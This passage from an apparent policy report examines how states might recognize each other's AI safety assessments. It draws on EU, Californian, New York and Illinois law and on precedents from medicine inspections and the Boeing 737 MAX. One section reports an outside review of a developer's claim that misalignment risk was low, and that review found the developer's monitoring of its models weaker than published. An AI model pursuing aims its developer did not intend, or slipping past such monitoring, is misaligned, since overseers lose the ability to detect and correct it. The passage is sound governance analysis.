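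Developers still choose their evaluators. The Code rules out evaluators whose finances or management depend on the developer. The European Commission's *Call for participants* explains that the AI Office is working with experts on more detailed requirements for independence and qualifications. The Code's definition does not require evaluators to be in the European Union, so the British institute could test a model for a developer, and its results could go into the report to the AI Office. European officials would then be using foreign evidence, but they would not have to accept the British conclusion.

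#### What the AI Office can inspect

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand access to a model, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies what that access can include. Officials can ask for access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model. They can ask for the same access as the developer's own employees, and for more if the evaluation requires it. They can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what they are testing, so that the developer can't see secret weapons questions that it might otherwise use to train its next model.

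The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, the Commission can order temporary measures before it opens formal proceedings if it sees initial evidence that the developer has broken the law and there is a risk of serious damage. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

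These powers could support a process certificate better than anything the British or American institutes have. But the AI Office prefers to start with technical talks, so a foreign state could not assume that European officials had inspected a given model just because they had the power to.

### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and a final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final version requires the same frameworks and public reports as SB 53 (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

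The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including later training by the developer. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, choose safeguards, review both before a release and use outside assessors. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon, but excludes information that people could find in much the same form without AI.

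The threshold of 10^26 operations leaves out many models. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that only three models exceeded it in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. About fifteen more were above 10^25 operations, the level at which the strictest European duties begin. Computing power is also only a rough guide to weapons uplift, because developers keep finding ways to achieve the same ability with less training. The EU can classify a smaller model as a serious risk, while California's legislators dropped a similar but slower procedure from their bill. A state that recognized only developers covered by SB 53 might overlook a company whose efficient model was just as dangerous.

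Neither state approves a developer's thresholds or decides whether it may release a model. Their laws mainly require companies to publish their promises, keep them and be truthful about them. Officials can enforce those promises, but a company with lax thresholds faces less risk of enforcement than one that makes ambitious promises and misses them.

#### Modified models

In California a developer must publish a new report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The legislature lets each developer define in its framework what counts as a substantial change. Outsiders can read and criticize the definition, but it may differ between companies. New York has the same reporting duty for modified models, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The European rule is stricter in one respect, because a developer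 must finish a full risk assessment before it offers a change that undermines its earlier assessment.

Other companies can modify a model too, especially if its developer has published the weights. In a December 2025 memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul said that a developer reporting an incident with such a model could describe the limits of its knowledge. This is fair to the developer, but it also means that a certificate for the original developer's procedures would provide little information about a version that someone else has retrained.

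#### Outside checks and enforcement

Large developers in both states must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. According to CSIS, legislators in both states considered requiring outside evaluation. The first version of RAISE included the requirement, but legislators dropped it after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

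New York has somewhat stronger enforcement. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* puts New York's maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation in California. New York's financial regulator will also have an office that can write further rules and may require more reports. Even the higher penalty is small for a company with at least $500 million in revenue, so the threat of bad publicity may deter violations more than the fine does.

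### A federal rule in place of a state rule

SB 53 contains a small domestic form of recognition. Developers normally have to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The office may instead accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's own reporting rules. The text of the section, as published by CounselStack, a legal research site, sets out how this works:

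1. The office checks that the federal reporting standard is substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter, and that it aims to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.
2. It designates the federal standard in a state regulation.
3. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to the office.
4. As long as the developer meets the federal standard, California treats it as complying with the state's reporting rules. If it fails to meet the standard, it violates California law.
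5. If the federal standard ceases to qualify, the office must revoke the designation.

California can accept a federal standard even if incident reports never go to California. This would save developers duplicate work, but the state might lose early information about incidents. California can still punish a developer that breaks the federal standard. Even voluntary federal guidance becomes binding in California for any developer that chooses to rely on it. If the incident reporting that President Trump's task force announced in October 2026 takes the form of a federal rule or guidance document, California could consider accepting it.

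Countries could adapt this design to an international agreement. Britain, for example, could accept a developer's reports under European rules while keeping the right to penalize the developer for failing to make them. Britain and the EU would still have to decide what "substantially equivalent" means. New York requires reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days, so California could easily accept New York's deadline as strict enough, but New York could hardly accept California's. The European Code sets the deadline according to the harm, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to property.

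The clause covers only incident reporting, so California cannot use it to accept a federal finding that a model is safe or to excuse a developer from having a framework. Reporting is also much easier to compare than testing, because officials can check a deadline and a list of required facts without expertise in virology.

### Foreign assessment bodies under the AI Act

Article 39 of the AI Act also allows organizations in countries that have an agreement with the European Union to do the work of European "notified bodies", which check certain AI systems before sale. These organizations must meet the same requirements as European bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. In *Recital 127*, an explanatory passage at the start of the law, legislators urge the European Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements for this purpose.

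However, the clause does not appear to reach general-purpose models. It concerns conformity assessment, which the definition quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 39* limits to checking whether a high-risk AI system meets the requirements for such systems. High-risk systems are products for particular sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants. The rules for general-purpose models are in a different chapter, and the Commission supervises their developers itself. An approved Canadian body might one day check a recruitment program built on a frontier model, but it would not assess whether that model could help somebody make a virus.

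Even for high-risk systems, the European Union would be recognizing foreign assessors who apply European requirements, not accepting foreign requirements. The same approach could suit frontier models, since a British or Canadian institute could test them against European tiers and report to the AI Office. The Union would need a new agreement for this, and probably a new legal basis if the results were to bind the Commission. In the meantime, the Commission can invite independent experts to apply for evaluation work. If it considered the American testing center, it would have to take into account the center's agreements with the developers it tests.

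### How far governments can trust developers' own judgments

Evidence from 2025 suggests that developers differed widely in how seriously they tested their models. CSIS cites an index by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In that index, only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological terrorism. The index measures what companies disclosed, so some may have done more than they reported. But a recognizing state would also have to rely on developers' disclosures unless someone inspected the developers.

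In November 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which now covers help with new kinds of these weapons. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which covers existing kinds. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in the November 2026 post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that tests of this kind would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

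This doubt matters more for a process certificate than for a model finding. A government that accepts only the finding about Mythos 5.2 relies on the tests having worked for that model. If it accepts Anthropic's procedures, it also relies on them to work for later models, including one that might make such a jump.

METR examined another of Anthropic's judgments in greater depth. On October 20, 2026, it published a review of the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The review shows what can happen when outsiders check a developer's reasoning, but it did not concern weapons and provides no evidence about whether Anthropic's biology finding is correct.

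METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The reason for a favorable conclusion matters if another state wants to rely on it, because strong safeguards might carry over to the next model, but the protection from limited abilities could disappear with one release.

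METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign official who read only the public report could have formed too favorable a view. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting an outside group review and criticize the material. One review cannot show how often withheld evidence would change an assessor's mind, but it is a strong reason not to certify a developer on published documents alone. The problem could be worse for weapons, where developers have better reasons to keep details secret.

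### Audits and the missing parts of a certificate

Illinois has gone further than California and New York. On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed a law requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, the first such requirement in any US state (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A pending bill in Michigan would also require outside checks. In June 2025, a report commissioned by California's governor proposed that independent experts evaluate the models themselves.

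*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the Illinois audits have a narrower purpose, which is to check whether a company follows its own framework. Auditors could catch a developer that skipped a promised test or released a model before its safeguards were ready. But a company with undemanding thresholds could pass easily, much as a software vendor can obtain a Common Criteria certificate for a modest list of security claims. A recognizing state would want both these audits and the proposed outside model evaluations, because an evaluator might find a dangerous ability that the developer had missed despite following every procedure.

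Governments would need a common standard before they could turn a framework into a process certificate. The European Code is the best starting point because it already specifies the steps of an assessment, the contents of a report and many grounds for repeating the assessment. For weapons, governments would have to replace each company's own tiers with shared ones, agree on what to compare a model with when measuring its added help, and decide how much error to tolerate. Without such a standard, two honest auditors could certify developers that accept very different risks.

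The auditor would have to be independent of the developer in practice as well as on paper. If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid findings that would lose it the contract. A regulator could instead choose the auditor from an approved list and charge the developer for the work. Illinois requires the auditor to be independent but makes the developer hire it. Aviation regulators have delegated even more, letting Boeing's own staff do some certification work.

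Auditors would also need access to unpublished test results, internal decisions and the models themselves. The Commission's rules on access are a good template, although an auditor would not need the weights for every check. To judge whether a company follows its framework, the auditor could pick several past updates at random and trace each one from the first test to the release decision. The auditor should also repeat some weapons tests on a version of the model without safeguards. Both the auditors and some of the recognizing state's officials would need security clearances for classified results.

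Finally, somebody would need the power to withdraw the certificate. The European Union can restrict or recall a model and fine its developer, while US states can impose penalties, but they have no certificate to revoke. A certifying state that withdrew a certificate would have to tell its partners immediately and explain whether the fault affected a single model or the developer's procedures. If the procedures had failed, recognizing states would have to reconsider every model the developer had released under them.

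## Relying on another state's inspectors: the EU–US agreement on medicine factories

Medicine regulators already rely on each other's judgments of how companies work, as states would have to under a process certificate for AI developers. Since November 2017 the European Union and the United States have accepted each other's routine inspections of medicine factories. Inspectors judge whether a factory follows good manufacturing practice (GMP), which covers raw materials, operating procedures, laboratory tests and the investigation of faults. Regulators on the other side can then read the report instead of sending their own inspectors.

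The inspector judges the manufacturer's process. Each side still decides for itself which medicines to approve and what to do about a bad factory, because accepting a report only means relying on its factual findings. Suppose French inspectors find contaminated equipment. If a European authority issues a statement of non-compliance, the factory can no longer market its products in the EU. The FDA might respond to the same facts with a warning letter, which is only advisory (FDA, *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers*, 2023).

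Under their agreement, the EU and the United States exchange full inspection reports, so each side sees the evidence behind the other's conclusions. Most similar agreements between medicine regulators rely on certificates, according to the National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020).

### Why the first attempt failed

The EU and the US first agreed to recognize each other's inspections in an annex to a 1998 trade agreement. The annex gave the FDA three years, from December 1998, to decide whether the inspection systems of the 15 member states were equivalent to its own. GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (August 1999), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the FDA had a plan but had not settled how to apply the annex's roughly 30 criteria. The FDA expected its assessment teams to work this out as they went, and it intended to make no final judgments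 until the three years ended. It estimated that the work would take about $10 million and 125 staff-years, including the first year of operation.

The three years ended on November 30, 2001, without a decision or a formal extension. The European Commission's *Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRAs) and Key Elements* (2004) reported little activity since then. European officials had repeatedly asked the FDA for a program to evaluate member states, most recently in March 2003. The two sides did set up a system for alerting each other to dangerous products. Meanwhile, the EU's agreements on factory inspections with Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland and Japan came into operation.

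In 2012 Congress authorized the FDA to recognize inspections by foreign regulators that the agency judged capable. It also allowed the FDA to share trade secrets from inspections with foreign governments that could protect them. FDA staff began observing European audits in 2014, and the EU and the United States signed a new annex in early 2017.

The new annex in *Decision No 1/2017* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017) has only seven criteria. An authority needs legal power to inspect, controls on conflicts of interest, the ability to evaluate and reduce risks, proper oversight of its factories, sufficient resources, trained inspectors, and the means to protect the public from bad medicines. Its procedures don't have to be identical to the FDA's.

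The annex also specified which documents each authority had to submit and how many assessments the FDA had to finish by each of five dates. Recognition could start once eight authorities had passed, so those countries did not have to wait for the rest. If the FDA received all the documents on time but did not finish the assessments by July 15, 2019, the annex would lapse.

### How the FDA assesses an inspectorate

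The FDA calls its examination of a foreign inspectorate a capability assessment. It has five steps:

1. European officials audit the national inspectorate under the EU's Joint Audit Programme, with FDA staff as observers. The auditors use 78 indicators, based on those of an international scheme to which more than 50 regulators belong.
2. During the audit, the national inspectors inspect a factory while the auditors and the FDA's observers watch them at work.
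3. The FDA examines the country's laws on manufacturing practice and its rules on conflicts of interest.
4. The FDA reads the audit report and any corrections the auditors required. It also reads four inspection reports, including the one from the observed inspection, and checks the training records of the inspectors involved. The inspectorate must also supply its operating procedures and a list of the factories it oversees.
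5. Within 70 days of receiving an English translation of the documents, the FDA decides whether the authority is capable. If the answer is no, it must explain what the authority has to correct, and the EU can then ask for a reassessment.

The FDA builds on an audit that Europeans conduct anyway, but draws its own conclusion. The EU assessed the FDA similarly, by auditing it and comparing legal requirements, and finished in mid-2017.

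The FDA assessed member states one by one because EU law sets the overall requirements but leaves countries some discretion in applying them. The results support this choice, since a single judgment on the whole EU would have hidden differences between countries. The FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* shows that the agency recognized Malta's inspectors for human medicines except sterile products, biological products and highly potent drugs. It recognized Slovakia's inspectors only for certain active ingredients in oral medicines.

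The FDA met all five deadlines. The table combines the annex's schedule with the dates in *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026), from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). EMA's list leaves out the United Kingdom, which has since left the EU. PharmTech's *FDA to Recognize Inspections from EU Drug Authorities* (2017) includes it among the first eight.

| Deadline | Total assessments due | Countries newly recognized by then |
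|---|---|---|
| November 1, 2017 | 8 | Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| March 1, 2018 | 12 | Czechia, Greece, Hungary, Romania |
| June 1, 2018 | 14 | Ireland, Lithuania |
| December 1, 2018 | 20 | Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Portugal |
| July 15, 2019 | 28 | Bulgaria, Cyprus, Germany, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia |

The FDA recognized Slovakia last, on July 11, 2019, four days before the final deadline. It could also have met the deadline by rejecting Slovakia, but the annex freed European importers from retesting American medicines only after the FDA had recognized every member state, so a rejection would have delayed this benefit for the whole EU. Both sides therefore had a reason to prefer a narrow recognition to a rejection.

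### Inspections avoided and resources moved

*Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019), an article by an FDA official, reported that the agency had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reviewing information from European regulators. The EU had also conducted 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had conducted 14 at the EU's request.

According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), European reports replaced about 100 FDA inspections for human medicines in the fiscal year that ended in September 2019, more than 160 in 2020 and almost 200 in 2023. The FDA carried out 1,065 drug inspections worldwide in fiscal 2023, so the European reports spared it considerable work. The FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*, written for Congress, lists 368 recognized surveillance inspections for the EU in fiscal 2025, but that figure also includes animal medicines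 and cannot be compared directly with GAO's.

The FDA says the agreement lets it move inspectors to riskier factories elsewhere. GAO's figures only partly support this. In Germany, FDA inspections fell by 71% between fiscal 2019 and 2023, from 69 to 20, while the agency's total fell by 36%. But India and China together received about 28% of FDA inspections in both years. The pandemic and a shortage of investigators make it hard to isolate the agreement's effect, since the FDA might have inspected even fewer Indian and Chinese factories without it.

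The European pharmaceutical industry federation EFPIA found about 25% fewer inspections in its member survey for 2025 than in 2015–2019, according to GMP Publishing's *EFPIA*. The industry sees this as a possible sign that regulators rely on each other more.

These numbers measure how much work was saved, but they don't show whether medicines became safer. Abdoo acknowledges that a National Academies committee that studied such agreements around the world found a surprising lack of data on their successes and difficulties. The number of inspections would fall whether regulators were avoiding duplicate visits or overlooking bad factories.

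The agreement also helps the FDA least in India and China, which have nearly 40% of the foreign factories that supply the American market. The FDA told GAO that it had not pursued agreements with either country because their regulators had limited capacity and less mature rules. European inspectors visit factories there, but the FDA used their reports in place of its own inspections fewer than five times in fiscal 2023. Some of these factories make medicines for Europe and the United States on separate production lines, so a European inspection may not cover the American line.

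### What each side kept

Both sides can still inspect any factory in the other's territory, though they expect to do so only in exceptional cases. They must give notice, and the local authority may join the visit. The FDA may inspect a factory itself if, for example, a confidential informant reports a problem or the European inspection had a different scope. Sunscreens with a protection factor are drugs in the United States but cosmetics in Europe, so there may be no suitable European report on a factory that makes them.

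A regulator can also reject a single report, for instance if the report contains serious inconsistencies or patients receive defective medicine from the factory. The regulator must give its reasons and may ask the inspectors for clarification. If the problem lies with the inspecting authority, the other side can suspend recognition of that authority's work. It then continues to accept the authority's older reports unless it has health or safety concerns about them.

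Between inspections, each side must warn the other about defects, recalls, counterfeits and possible serious shortages. A recognized authority must supply a report within 30 days of a request and answer a request for a new inspection within 15 days. If it declines to inspect, the requesting side may do so itself.

Recognition also depends on continued audits. The FDA requires European authorities to be audited every five or six years. It may observe these audits, and it can conduct its own if six years pass without one. EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026) records nine on-site audits of European inspectorates in 2025, and an FDA representative attended all of the group's meetings that year.

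### The agreement in 2026

The agreement now also covers animal medicines. The FDA recognized the first 16 member states for these on May 30, 2023, and finished assessing all the responsible EU authorities on May 29, 2026. From that date, European importers no longer had to retest animal medicines made and tested in the United States. Importers of human medicines had stopped such retesting in July 2019.

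Since October 1, 2025, European authorities can also choose to rely on FDA inspections in third countries, after assessing each case. The agreement already allowed this in 2017, but the Europeans ran a pilot first.

In June 2026, the agreement was still not being applied to vaccines for people, medicines made from blood plasma, experimental medicines, or advanced therapies such as gene therapy. It permanently excludes blood, plasma itself, and human tissues and organs. Routine recognition also does not cover the inspections the FDA conducts before it approves a particular medicine. The agency first wants each side to understand the other's program for these inspections.

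### Who could inspect AI developers?

A state that accepts a foreign process certificate for an AI developer has to trust the inspectors behind it. The capability assessment is a practical way to decide whether to trust them. Suppose Britain began inspecting AI companies and Canada wanted to rely on the results. Canadian officials could observe an audit of the British inspectorate and watch its staff inspect a developer. They could also read several earlier reports and check whether the inspectors had financial ties to the industry. If the British inspectors knew more about hacking than about biology, Canada could recognize them for hacking alone, much as the FDA limited its recognition of Malta and Slovakia.

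An assessment based on the EU–US agreement would need only four inspection reports, but probably no government could supply that many today. The British and American institutes mainly test AI models rather than inspect developers' procedures, and they lack the legal power to inspect that the FDA requires. In Illinois, private auditors will do this work, so a foreign assessor would want to know who in the state government checks the auditors.

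The European Commission's AI Office comes closest. It has had the legal powers only since August 2026, so it is unlikely to have built up a record of full inspections yet. It also has no common standard like GMP to inspect against. Foreign officials could ask to join its first inspections instead of waiting for that record. FDA staff began observing European audits more than two years before the new annex was signed.

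Location would be another difficulty, because many leading AI developers are American. The medicines agreement requires each side to accept the other's reports only on factories in the inspecting authority's own territory. Accepting reports on factories elsewhere is optional. Under the same rule, Canada would not have to accept a European inspection of OpenAI in California, and the United States has no federal inspectorate for AI developers that Canada could assess instead. An AI agreement would therefore need to require each side to accept the other's inspections in third countries.

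The medicines agreement works for frequent production because each batch doesn't need its own factory inspection. The manufacturer tests each batch and signs a certificate that it meets the approved specification. An AI developer could likewise certify small updates under a change plan. But a new base model has no approved specification to match, and resembles a new medicine more than another batch of an old one. Even if states recognized the developer's process, each would still decide whether to accept that model, just as the EU and the United States still approve medicines separately.

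An AI agreement would also need shorter deadlines. The June 2026 restrictions on Fable 5 began and ended in less time than a medicine regulator is allowed for sending a requested report. If inspectors found that a developer had skipped its weapons tests, partner states would need to know within hours or days. Auditing the inspectorate every five or six years would be too infrequent, because inspectors would have to learn new ways of testing models between audits.

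## Aircraft approval and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities rely on each other for more than factory inspections. When a European airline buys a new Boeing jet, European regulators depend on an American finding that the design is safe, on Boeing employees who did part of the checking, and on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which supervised them. Aviation regulators therefore recognize a finding about a product, a manufacturer's procedures and a state's oversight all at once. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and severely tested this arrangement.

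### Type certificates, delegation and country ratings

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. *Aircraft Certification* (Sovero, 2026) explains that the FAA oversees the design, production and airworthiness of American civil aircraft, and that large passenger airplanes must meet their own set of federal standards. The manufacturer uses analysis, ground tests and test flights to show that the design complies. A type certificate resembles a model finding because it covers one identified design. Each airplane built to that design also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. AI models need no equivalent certificate for each copy, because every copy of a model's weights is identical.

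US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified people outside government. Under its Organization Designation Authorization program, a unit of the manufacturer's employees can approve documents, find that a design meets the standards and issue certificates on the FAA's behalf. The FAA supervises the unit and keeps some findings for its own engineers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that most aviation authorities delegate work in some form. The authorization resembles a process certificate, but it gives a company more power than AI developers have when they assess themselves, because a Boeing employee's signature can count as the government's finding.

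The FAA also rates other countries' aviation authorities. Its International Aviation Safety Assessment program (IASA), which began in 1992, examines whether they meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. FAA assessors look at the country's aviation laws, the authority's staff and resources, and how it licenses pilots, inspects airlines and resolves safety problems. The FAA puts countries that meet the standards in Category 1 and the others in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under an American flight number. Mexico fell to Category 2 in May 2021 and returned to Category 1 in September 2023.

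IASA is a narrow form of system recognition. It assesses how a country supervises its airlines, not whether it can approve a new airplane design. Each rating also applies to a whole country, even if its airlines differ widely. The European Union, by contrast, can ban individual airlines, as it did with Indonesia's Lion Air between 2007 and 2016. The FAA kept Indonesia in Category 2 for most of that period. A later Lion Air crash exposed a failure in the FAA's own oversight.

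### How Europe and the United States validate each other's approvals

States rely on bilateral agreements to recognize each other's approvals of aircraft designs. *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), governs approvals between the United States and the European Union. Each authority recognizes the other's certification system, and EASA's recognition explicitly includes the FAA's use of delegates. The authority that first approves a design checks it against both sides' requirements. The other then "validates" the result, usually by issuing its own certificate after a limited review.

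The current version, Revision 7, took effect on November 18, 2024, according to ARSA's *FAA, EASA Publish TIP 7 & Update AIR Contacts*. FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* lists an amended text from June 2025. The depth of review depends on how new or safety-critical a design is.

| Procedure | Typical use | What the recognizing authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor changes, most repairs, and larger changes that raise no listed concern and need no revised certificate | Issues no approval of its own, but can audit a sample later |
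| Streamlined validation | Larger changes that raise no listed concern but need a revised certificate | Issues its approval within 15 working days, without technical review |
| Technical validation | New airplane types, and changes that involve new technology, a novel use of existing technology or a listed safety topic | Reviews selected points before it issues its approval |

A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, strength, reliability or operation. All other changes are major. A major change goes to technical validation if it meets any of ten criteria. One criterion is that the change affects a "safety emphasis item", a topic on which the recognizing authority wants to be involved. EASA recently added system safety requirements to its list for large American airplanes, and the FAA added human factors (how people interact with machines) to its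 own list in 2022.

Even technical validation is selective. The recognizing authority writes a work plan that names the points it will examine, and its managers must approve any request to read a test report or similar evidence. It relies on the certifying authority for everything outside the plan. It must also process each application under the certifying authority's classification of the change, though it can mark a classification it disagrees with for a later audit. The FAA and EASA record the hours they spend on validation because they want to reduce their involvement further.

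This saves much duplicate work and directs attention to unfamiliar features. But the certifying authority can only report a feature as novel if it knows about it, and the FAA did not know enough about the 737 MAX.

### A new airplane under an old certificate

In June 2012, Boeing applied to have the MAX approved as a change to the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of that design, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017 by amending the 737's type certificate.

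Under a rule for changed products, the changed parts and any parts they affect normally have to meet the latest standards, except where this would be impractical or add little safety. Unaffected parts can stay under older standards. Only a "substantial" change requires a new type certificate. The FAA's guidance on that term focused on large structural changes and did not treat changes to software or the crew's role as substantial.

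The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to keep the airplane's handling consistent with those models. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail. MCAS used data from only one of the airplane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the airplane meets the oncoming air.

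These sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and none of the changes affected them, so the rule did not require a new assessment. But a faulty sensor could now trigger MCAS, which the previous 737 did not have. The Joint Authorities Technical Review therefore recommended that regulators also examine "areas affecting a change", and that they assume a change affects the whole aircraft until the manufacturer shows otherwise.

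MCAS changed during the approval process. Boeing first designed it for certain high-speed turns and later extended it to low speeds, which made it much more aggressive. Some certification documents still described the earlier version. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognize a malfunction and begin to correct it within four seconds, while MCAS moved the stabilizer only a little over one degree. The reviewers found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind this assumption. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the problem.

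### What the FAA delegated and what it missed

The FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the project's certification plans and later delegated more. FAA engineers at first kept responsibility for the system safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated those too. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers. Two technical staff were assigned to each Boeing airplane program, and some were new to the work.

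Some FAA staff had heard of MCAS, but the information was spread across many documents and separate groups. Boeing removed a description of MCAS from the draft manual for flight crews, so the FAA board that assessed pilot training did not fully understand the function either. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA specialists would probably have demanded a special analysis if they had known the details, because MCAS used the stabilizer in a new way. That analysis would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise and lower the nose. The review made this judgment after the crashes, but it is plausible because the danger followed from the design and known aerodynamics.

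The reviewers also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Boeing's procedures required these employees to try to solve problems inside their unit first. They could contact FAA experts about some technical questions, but had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. An employee worried about a design might reasonably have hesitated to call.

The congressional inquiry reached harsher conclusions. After an 18-month investigation, Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which they said had become too close to Boeing. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), their main themes included production pressure, faulty assumptions, a culture of concealment and the conflicting loyalties of Boeing employees who represented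 the FAA. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts.

The international reviewers argued that even extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator stays involved and informed. The two inquiries are compatible on the central point, because a regulator with too few experts can miss a danger whether or not it also favors the company. But more staff would not have been enough if managers were willing to overrule them.

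Both inquiries also showed that compliance does not guarantee safety. The international reviewers found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding which standards applied to the MAX as a changed product. A foreign auditor who checked only for compliance with those rules could have given them a good report.

### What foreign authorities accepted

EASA validated the MAX in 2017, when the FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* (2015) were in force. As part of its own review, EASA recommended in a formal document that Boeing submit an analysis of how single and multiple failures would affect the whole aircraft. Boeing produced such an analysis but kept it as an internal document instead of submitting it for certification. EASA's recommendation identified useful evidence but did not ensure that regulators received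 it.

In September 2017 the FAA and EASA signed a revision to their safety agreement that let them accept more of each other's approvals without technical involvement, as AviTrader's *FAA and EASA update aviation safety agreement* (2017) reported. The revision shows that their trust in each other was growing after the FAA had already missed the danger of MCAS, though it cannot explain EASA's approval of the MAX, which came earlier. The airplane had entered service with a Malaysian airline that May and had not yet crashed, so its record gave foreign authorities no reason for alarm.

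On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot traveling in the cockpit recognized what was happening and told the crew how to cut electrical power to the stabilizer. The captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The next day, MCAS pushed the same airplane's nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

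On November 7, the FAA issued an emergency directive on how crews should respond to unwanted stabilizer movement, but it let the MAX keep flying. On March 10, 2019, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed all 157 people on board. Foreign authorities had relied on the FAA's approval of the airplane, but they grounded it before the FAA did. China grounded its MAX fleet on March 11, EASA followed on March 12, and the FAA acted on March 13.

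### Europe's own review and the reforms

AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* described the international review as a blow to the FAA's long-standing position as the leading aviation authority. Before the MAX returned, aviation authorities worked together but also did more of their own checks. American, Canadian, Brazilian and European officials and airline crews met in London in September 2020 to review the proposed pilot training, according to Good Morning America.

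In its review of the fixes, FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands first among the safety issues. Boeing changed the software so that MCAS compares both sensors and acts only once each time they show a dangerous angle. The FAA cleared the airplane in November 2020. EASA cleared it in January 2021, after conducting its own test flights and examining the flight controls beyond MCAS. EASA required broadly the same fixes as the FAA, but also let pilots switch off a false stall warning that shakes the control column and temporarily banned autopilot use for certain precision approaches.

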